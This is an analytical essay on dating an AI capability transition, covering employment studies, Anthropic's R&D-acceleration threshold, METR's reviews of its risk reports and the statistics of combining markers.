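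Such an index would barely change with the losses in the ADP data. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of that sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in those jobs comes to about 0.6% of all employees. If experienced staff in the same occupation took over the work, the index wouldn't change at all. The Yale result is therefore good evidence against mass displacement by August 2025, but weak evidence against a fall in junior hiring.

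Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who used AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after the tools appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving only about 3% of their time, which helps explain the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

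The Danish surveys ended before AI agents became common, so the study cannot rule out a transition in 2025 or 2026. Data on pay and hours also reveal little about people that employers never hired.

Results can depend on a single occupation. The Daily Herald reported BLS figures for 18 occupations, totaling about 10 million jobs, that the agency considers exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare sector, the fall was 1.6%.

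### How many white-collar jobs are missing?

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimated that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The number of these jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They suspect AI but also mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring.

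The fall of 700,000 is the difference between two counts of actual jobs. The gap of 1.5 million is the difference between actual and projected employment, so it depends on the growth rate assumed. Earlier in the year, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist estimated a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs* (Levanon, 2026). Levanon used a slightly larger group of industries and projected employment forward at their 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year. That period contains no recession, whereas 2005–2019 includes the financial crisis.

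The table shows how Levanon's estimate changes with the assumed growth rate. Each path starts from the December 2019 level. The dates are based on the assumption that employment reached Levanon's trend in November 2022, as it roughly did, and then declined steadily to its February 2026 level.

| Assumed growth without AI | Missing jobs, February 2026 | Employment falls below the path |
|---|---|---|
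| 1.9% a year | 3.0 million | Late 2022 |
| 1.4% a year | 1.9 million | Summer 2023 |
| 1.0% a year | 1.0 million | Mid-2024 |
| 0.5% a year | About zero | Early 2026 |

The choice of trend also affects how the decline is explained. Levanon argues that these industries did not overhire, because employment only just reached its old trend in 2022 before drifting below it. If the trend is instead growth of 1% a year, these industries had about 900,000 more jobs than expected in late 2022, and much of the later decline would be a correction. An ageing population is one reason growth might have slowed without AI.

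The peak does not depend on the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak in Levanon's industries to November 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and the next employer survey covered the period around 12 December, so AI could have caused the peak only if employers cut back within about two weeks.

The next benchmark may change the results for some industries. The preliminary revision for March 2026 adds 87,000 jobs, or 3%, to the information industry, which includes much of the technology business. That is about a third of the 246,000 jobs Levanon found missing there. The revision adds just 96,000 jobs across all the industries in Levanon's group.

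### What else happened in 2022

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending. That year, a tax change also stopped US firms from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. Any of these could have reduced hiring around when ChatGPT was released, but they probably did not all affect the same jobs.

Higher interest rates should do the most harm in industries that depend on borrowing, such as construction, where few jobs are exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the relative fall in young workers' employment hardly changed, going from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates began to come down. But the control relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it could miss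 how the 2022 rises affected software companies or consultancies.

Losses caused by the end of the hiring boom or the tax change should be concentrated in technology, but the observed losses remain much the same when computer occupations are excluded and are only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. An ordinary downturn also fits poorly with the evidence in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the earlier episodes it examines, employment in exposed jobs fell for both young and older workers. In the recent one, employment in exposed jobs fell for young workers relative to other jobs, but not noticeably for older workers, although the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

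Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it may make juniors more difficult to train, and many of the jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler compared the two explanations using online profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounted for the decline in junior hiring while AI exposure did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP's records and got the opposite result. Until someone explains why the two datasets give different results, neither is strong evidence for either explanation.

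The evidence most specific to AI comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its Claude models and whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points, and the association was weaker for older workers. Collaborative use showed no such pattern among young workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this result, but jobs that are easy to automate may differ from other jobs in ways nobody has measured.

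Separate break dates for each occupation would be a stronger test. A rise in interest rates reaches most employers at about the same time, whereas AI should affect an occupation only once models become useful for its work. If AI is the cause, hiring of translators, programmers and accountants should weaken in roughly the order in which models became able to do those jobs. Figures for single occupations are noisy, so the test would need a nearly complete monthly record of employment by age and occupation, which the US does not have.

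### Hiring can change before AI can do the work

Even that test assumes that employers respond to what AI can do now, but hiring a junior is an investment, so they may respond to what they expect AI to do later. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $20,000 more than they produce in the first year and earns it $15,000 in each later year. Over five years, the firm gains $40,000. If managers expect AI to take over the job after two years, they expect to lose $5,000 on the trainee, so they stop hiring now.

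The same firm would keep its trained staff, who already earn more for it than they cost. Expectations alone could therefore explain why payroll records show less hiring of young people without more dismissals. The fall in hiring would then be a leading indicator of a capability transition, or a false alarm if the managers were wrong.

Employment can also lag far behind capability. A firm first has to redesign the work and learn to trust the system. If it would rather not dismiss anyone, it then has to wait for people to leave. If 20% leave each year and the firm hires nobody, it needs about three years to halve its staff.

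Some capabilities may never reduce employment. If AI lets each worker produce 25% more, a firm needs 20% fewer people for the same output, but if lower prices raise its sales by 25%, it keeps everyone. An analyst who finds a break in employment therefore cannot date the capability by subtracting a standard lag, because the true lag could be several years or even negative.

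## Did AI research at Anthropic cross its own acceleration threshold, and when?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in one of its safety rules, which applies when AI has made the company's progress twice as fast or when the company expects it to. It based the declaration on models it expected to build. Evidence from its existing models puts the speed-up close to twofold, but is too uncertain to show whether it has reached that level.

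### What counts as a doubling

The rule is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the definition of a doubling: "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. Anthropic checks that baseline by considering both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has actually sustained without such help.

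To meet the threshold, a company must double its pace, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A company that doubled its pace by buying chips or hiring people would not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The crossing is harder to date because the threshold requires AI to be the main cause of the speedup. A break in a capability index can show when progress sped up, but AI may have become the main cause only later. The threshold also counts an expected doubling, so Anthropic can meet it before the doubling appears in any data.

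### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026, Anthropic was still asking whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company's risk report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been unanimous and reassuring even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%.

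Five participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought the survey's title and wording could lead people to understate the model's abilities, and that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could add to the bias.

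METR also argued that the survey's threshold was too narrow. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic wrote the report. For earlier warning, METR recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research inputs.

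### Self-reports and lines of code

Anthropic has also asked staff how much AI multiplies their productivity. The commenter wunan said that an earlier system card gave a median of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x, but suspected that these figures were inflated. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was 4x. Cotra notes that by November, staff were informally reporting about 12x with internal models.

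METR's experiments give good reason to distrust the size of these numbers. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the original group and by 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, though the developers and tasks missing from the trial may have been the ones AI helped most. METR had also found that developers' own estimates of their speed-up could be quite unreliable.

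People may also mean different things by "4 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It describes a figure of 4 as very unlikely by that definition. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but still spends half the day in meetings could also report 4 in good faith.

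Code output can be measured without relying on staff's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This marker has a short effect lag because it measures research activity instead of finished models. But a change in how engineers write code is not the same as a change in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

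Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if code has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and everything else has a weight of two-thirds, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2, even if nothing else improves. With a weight of one-fifth for code, the same increase would raise output by only about 50%. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

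### The August report

In its next risk report, published in August and covering events up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgment than before, partly because its most concrete tests were again becoming saturated (Benzinga, 2026). The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

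The private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

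On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Estimates of the pace of progress were too imprecise for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to settle the question. But readers of the public report had little reason to consider July a possible date until METR described the private figures nearly three months later.

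### METR's measurement

METR published a broader study on the same day. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied its records and held about fifteen interviews.

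Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index has recently grown by about 29 points a year, so its earlier growth was about 15 points a year.

That interval is good evidence of a speed-up but can't show whether it reached a factor of two. Other reasonable ways of handling the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first would mean that Anthropic's real speed-up was smaller than estimated, and so less likely to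 have reached the threshold.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, though a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR's researchers. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 and would easily meet the requirement that it account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

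Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The published index is therefore only part of METR's case. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

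### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

An Anthropic system card for one of its Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's estimate rose to 1.9 after it added recent internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Without the internal models, the record could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above its old trend, while the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above it. The internal models add newer and higher scores, which make that reading harder to support. A few such scores can also raise the estimated slope considerably, because points at the far end of a line influence its slope the most.

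Not all the added models provide independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, and inferred that they were other versions of the same pretrained models. If the earlier part of the series contained only released models, adding such versions to the later part would exaggerate the acceleration. At the recent pace, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress, and subtracting it from one year's gain would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.8.

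### A jump at Mythos

dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone does not explain the data, but finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a steeper slope fits quite well. In that version, the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times the earlier one. The distinction matters because a jump happens once, whereas the threshold concerns a sustained pace. If dprkay's lines are right, Anthropic gained a good deal in the past year without reaching a lasting doubling.

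A one-off increase in compute could have produced such a jump. Mythos belongs to a new class of models that is reportedly larger than Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that if Anthropic used more compute than its trend would predict, later models may return to a slower pace, though perhaps one still faster than before. METR's argument against compute as the cause is about how fast compute has grown, and published scores can't easily rule out a single large increase.

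### A late gain from reinforcement learning

Anthropic's break may have been the gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier, as nostalgebraist suspects. If so, AI need not have sped up research at all. The two companies would each have doubled their pace once, whereas AI assistance might have added a second acceleration and doubled the frontier's pace again.

The timing supports nostalgebraist's explanation for the start of the break. Research done before October 2025 relied on that year's coding tools, and METR's trials do not suggest those tools made developers close to twice as fast. Anthropic's staff may have used them better than open-source developers did, but to have caused the start of the break, AI would still have had to speed up research months before the improved models appeared. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late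 2025.

METR's answer is about why Anthropic's faster pace of improvement has continued. It thinks AI is the main reason, but most of the supporting evidence is redacted. The continued pace is not strong evidence by itself, because OpenAI's progress also continued at a faster rate after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Scores from more models could help separate the explanations. They should keep rising along roughly the new line if reinforcement learning caused a lasting change of pace, but the line should eventually become steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up research.

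### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. By the same argument, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

1. **Progress comes from better methods as well as more compute.** Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and designs. A method that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles it. If growth in training compute stays the same, better methods have to provide all the extra progress. When compute and methods had been contributing equally, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. When methods had contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve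 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. **Research needs experiments as well as people.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas model. Doubling labour alone then raises research output by only √2. To make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute for experiments, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
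3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labour, which raises the estimate to about 10 times after several months of accelerated progress.

The tenfold figure refers to speed, as if each researcher had ten days for every day in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

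The calculation also assumes AECI points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the index overstates a capability gain, the estimate for researchers overstates it even more. The table applies the first two steps to different values for the speed-up from AI, assuming methods and training compute had contributed equally beforehand. It does not include the increase from harder ideas.

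| Overall speed-up from AI | Required speed-up in methods | Researcher speed-up, labour weight one-half | Researcher speed-up, labour weight two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times | 9.9 times |

METR's uncertainty about the pace of progress therefore becomes a much wider range for researchers' productivity. Cotra says the true figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower than 10 times, and notes that the estimate is close to the 12 times that staff report. That agreement is only weak support, because people have judged the effects of AI on their own work poorly. The calculation is more useful for showing why Anthropic's policy separates the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. Even if staff were twice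 as productive, the company could be far from doubling its progress.

### Expected, observed or announced

Anthropic's wording changed quickly as it prepared its share offering. Zinner compares three versions of the same warning to investors. On 26 October, the company wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. In the amended document, it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company declared the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

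A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single released model and the other the company's future pace. But 10 November is only the date of the declaration. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected and when, and the forecasts METR saw were among the redacted evidence.

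October 2025 is a reasonable date for the change of pace, but probably too early for the threshold, because AI may not yet have been a substantial cause. Mythos Preview became available to staff on 24 February 2026, and any research it assisted would have needed time to improve later models. Mid-2026 is therefore a more plausible date for a doubling caused by AI. METR's judgment about the July models fits that timing, although it does not establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

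An average over the whole year could also obscure the crossing. Suppose the pace rose steadily from 1.3 times the old one in October 2025 to 2.5 times in October 2026. The average would be 1.9, matching METR's estimate, and the pace would have passed 2 in May 2026. A constant pace of 1.9 would give the same average without ever reaching 2. The policy's definition refers to a year's worth of progress, so anyone who required a full year of observation could not confirm a doubling that began in October 2025 until October 2026.

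The last requirement is that the trend seem likely to lead to more acceleration. It is even harder to tell from past scores when this requirement was met. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of September 2026 for an automated AI research intern, with a full automated researcher to follow by March 2028. The intern target is a threshold for what a system can do, closer to the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's February survey than to a doubling of progress. A system could do an intern's work under supervision while shortages of compute or good ideas kept the overall pace of research unchanged. Dating this threshold requires a definition of the intern's job and an agreed test that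 the system can pass or fail.

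## How can conflicting markers be combined into one date?

The markers give dates ranging from late 2022 to September 2026. Combining them makes sense only if they measure the same event. Even then, combining them helps less than their number suggests, because many share the same errors.

| Marker | What it measures | Effect lag | Publication lag | Usual revision | Main source of false signals | Date it now suggests |
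|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Success on tidy tasks, mostly code and mathematics | Little or none | Weeks after a model's release | Under a point for most record ECI scores | Saturation, and training aimed at the tests | February to October 2024; October 2025 at Anthropic |
| Compute and training records | Resources used in training, and how well base models predict text | Usually negative, since they move first | Months, or never | Compute estimates can be off by a factor of two to five | A stalled company that catches up, or a new tokenizer | February 2026 for OpenAI's loss |
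| Counts of discoveries | New software flaws, proofs and algorithms | Weeks to months | Days for some proofs, months for many flaws | Few withdrawals, but many late additions | More people searching | First half of 2026 for software flaws; May or September 2026 for mathematics |
| Productivity statistics | Output per hour worked | Probably years | Five weeks after the quarter | About 0.9 points on a quarter's annualised growth | Business cycles and investment booms | Early 2023, probably too soon for AI to be the cause |
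| Employment data | Jobs and hiring | Anything from negative to several years | Days to months | About 0.2% of all jobs in the yearly benchmark | Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom | Late 2022, with the cause in dispute |

An average of the dates from conflicting markers can be meaningless. One set of dates is November 2022 for employment, April 2024 for the ECI, October 2025 for Anthropic's index, February 2026 for OpenAI's loss and May 2026 for mathematics. Their average falls in early 2025, when none of these series changed.

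Some markers give no date. For example, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a single growth rate for the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

### How long it took to publish the breaks

| Break date | What sped up | Published by | Published in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Growth of the best ECI scores | Epoch AI | December 2025 | 20 months |
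| October 2025 | Growth of Anthropic's capability index | METR | November 2026 | 13 months |
| February 2026 | The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | Cotra and Denain | November 2026 | 9 months |

These delays are about as long as the 4 to 21 months the NBER committee took to announce the turning points of US recessions since 1990. The committee's dates have stood, but analysts still disagree about the size, cause or date of all three AI breaks. The recognition lags for AI are therefore still growing if they are measured until a date is settled.

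The delays shrink from one break to the next, which is weak evidence that recognition is getting faster. A break from February 2026 could be in the table by early December only if someone published it within about ten months. If another break happened that month and takes two years to find, it isn't in the table yet. The delays are also uncertain because the break dates are. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2024 break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which would put the delay between 16 and 33 months.

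An earlier hint came in March 2025, only 11 months after April 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report, published that month, described a possible speed-up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. However, the estimate relied on six data points, and only later models confirmed it. Counting hints as recognition would shorten the lag, but analysts would then also have to count hints that came to nothing, such as the apparent 1999 break in Canadian productivity that vanished when statisticians revised GDP.

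### Date first or combine first

Economists who date recessions have a similar problem, because production, sales and employment rarely turn in the same month. *Estimating turning points using large data sets* (Stock and Watson, 2014) compares two solutions.

- **Date, then combine.** The analyst finds the turning point in each series separately and then takes the mean, median or most common date.
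- **Combine, then date.** The analyst merges the series into one index, or uses a broad total such as GDP, and finds the turning point in that.

Early business-cycle researchers dated many series separately. The NBER committee now relies mainly on a few broad totals.

Stock and Watson tried both methods on US data from 1959 to 2010. For the date-first method, they looked for a turning point within a year of the NBER's date in each of 270 monthly series on production, employment, sales and income. The choice of method usually mattered little. At 12 of the 16 turning points, the most common date among the series, weighted by type, was within a month of the NBER's. Dating first also gave a measure of uncertainty, typically 1 to 1.6 months on either side, whereas the combine-first dates had no comparable standard errors.

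The methods disagree most when the turning points form more than one cluster. Around the December 2007 peak, the individual series turned at different times over about a year, with one cluster six months before the NBER's date and a slightly smaller one two months after it. The date-first method chose the earlier cluster, with a standard error of about a month, although most of the broad totals peaked within a month of the NBER's date. That standard error is misleadingly small because it reflects how precisely the data locate the larger cluster and doesn't include the uncertainty about which cluster to use.

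Whether the data showed a recession after the March 2001 peak depended on the series used. GDP measured by spending showed none. Three indexes built from the same four totals peaked in September 2000, while estimates that dated each series before combining the dates put the peak between October and December.

Combining the markers into one index before dating the peak also makes the date depend on the weights. Two of the indexes peaked in January 1980, matching the NBER's date, but a third peaked ten months earlier. The third index gave industrial production 58% of the weight and employment 7%, while the other two gave employment about half.

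The ECI is a combine-first marker, since Epoch AI merges dozens of benchmarks before looking for a break. Suppose it contained only two equally weighted benchmarks, and the pace of progress doubled on one in month 0 and on the other in month 18. The index would speed up in both months, each time by half as much as the benchmark that changed. In a long series, a search for a single bend would place it in month 9, when neither benchmark sped up.

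Dating each marker first lets analysts correct for lags before combining the dates. Stock and Watson estimated that employment series turn about 2.7 months after the economy as a whole, and income series about 2 months before it. They could estimate these lags because they had 16 turning points. AI has had perhaps three breaks, and no marker clearly shows them all. An analyst therefore can't work out how many months to subtract from a break in hiring.

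For AI, combining markers before dating them is reasonable for benchmarks that test similar skills and probably break at the same time, because averaging removes some of the noise in each. Markers as different as benchmark scores and payrolls need separate dates, and the analyst then has to decide whether those dates belong to the same event.

### Why ten benchmarks may be little better than one

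Suppose two markers each date a break with a standard error of 6 months, close to what Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 break implies. Averaging the two dates reduces the standard error to 4.2 months if their errors are independent, but only to 5.7 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

For n markers with the same error σ and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the formula is

combined error = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

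| Number of markers | Error if independent | Error if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| 5 | 2.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 1.9 months | 5.4 months |

With a correlation of 0.8, a thousand markers would still leave an error of 5.4 months, because averaging can't remove an error they all share.

Averaging in a poor marker can give a less accurate date than using the better marker alone. If one marker has an error of 6 months and another has an independent error of 12 months, their plain average has an error of 6.7 months. Giving the better marker four times the weight lowers this to 5.4 months. By the same reasoning, productivity data that can date a break only to within twenty years should get almost no weight.

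Nobody has published the correlation between the errors of AI benchmarks, but it is probably high because the benchmarks test the same models. If a company delays a release by three months, every index shows the same flat stretch. Developers also train their models for particular skills, which can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study of April 2026 all lean towards programming and mathematics, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

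Correlation also affects how much disagreement to expect between markers. Two independent dates with errors of 6 months typically differ by about 8.5 months, but with a correlation of 0.8 they typically differ by only 3.8 months. Epoch AI's dates for the ECI and for METR's time horizons, April and October 2024, are 6 months apart. That gap would be unremarkable for independent markers but is somewhat surprising for closely related ones. The two series may respond to different changes, or they may simply include different models.

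Pretraining loss is less closely tied to the benchmarks, so a matching break in both would have been good evidence of a general speed-up in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR expected one, but the capability indices showed none. When one series shows a break and another doesn't, averaging them would not produce a useful date, and it is more useful to ask what each series measures.

### Todd's attempt in the spring of 2026

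Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared benchmarks, company revenue, the productivity of AI researchers and the price of computing power. He concluded that an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting but that it was too early to tell.

The benchmarks seemed to conflict. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. On the public ECI, it appeared to be on trend, but Epoch AI had not scored the model, so Todd used an outside estimate. A reader pointed out that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's own figures. Todd had also used Anthropic's index to estimate the model's time horizon, at around 40 hours. So three apparent measurements of Mythos Preview all came from one number, and any error in that number would affect all three. Todd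 had heard that Anthropic made one such error by anchoring its index to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Todd liked revenue as a marker because it is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from adding the companies together. Todd put OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Combining the revenues first would therefore show an acceleration that dating each company separately would not.

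The price of renting chips was also an ambiguous signal. It normally falls by about 30% a year, but had risen by 30% in four months. Todd reasoned that more capable AI makes an hour of computing more valuable, but a shortage of chips would raise the price too.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of a 1.6-fold gain. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same 1.6 for engineering work, up from about 1.4 at the start of 2026. Since research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up AI progress only about 1.2-fold, too little to explain Mythos Preview. Todd thought the more likely explanations were a fluke, catching up with competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute.

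Todd was right to take the possibility of an acceleration at Anthropic seriously. METR later estimated that the company's index began rising 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, about six months before Todd wrote. For AI as a whole, Todd's caution still looks justified, because the ECI shows no break in early 2026.

The cause is less clear. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, which implies a much larger effect than Todd's 1.2-fold figure, but METR made its estimate half a year later. Cotra notes that the gain reported by Anthropic's staff rose from fourfold to about twelvefold over that period. Even if those figures are inflated, AI probably helped much more in the autumn than in the spring. A one-off gain from a larger model may also explain part of the result, as dprkay suspects.

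Todd ended with five things to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. For Anthropic, the answer depended on whether one release or two were counted. Its pace on the ECI had hardly changed after Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, but twelve days later Claude Fable 5 put the company well above the old trend.

### The case for a dating committee

Before the data arrive, a standing committee could write down what counts as a transition, which markers it will use and how many new models it will wait for. Otherwise, people can choose the marker that suits their argument. Someone who blames AI for weak hiring can date the transition to late 2022, and someone who doubts that AI is the cause can choose October 2025, three years after the hiring slump began.

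The committee would also keep a copy of every series it used, as it stood at the time. AI data change quickly, and often nobody archives the old figures in one place. METR first described the fall in OpenAI's loss as seven times faster than before, then within two weeks gave a range of four to ten times. Correcting the release date behind a single ECI record moves the 2024 break by about a month. Without the saved copies, nobody could later tell whether a date changed because of new models, corrected scores or a different method.

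Developers have begun to publish useful records. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, describes an Anthropic loss curve that runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. But a company that publishes such a chart once can choose when to do it and which models to show. A committee would need the figures on a fixed schedule, including for models the company never releases.

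METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing so far to the work of such a committee. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined performance data, training compute, staffing figures, staff surveys and interviews. METR combined these by judgment, without unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It reported that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Its experience suggests that a committee would need legal access to private data as well as good statistics, and might have to announce dates without publishing all its reasons.

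Definitions fixed in advance can also become outdated. A committee that had tied its definition to the leading benchmarks of 2023 would have had to replace many of them as they saturated. The NBER committee avoids this by giving its series no fixed weights, but its members must then use judgment, which advance rules were meant to limit.

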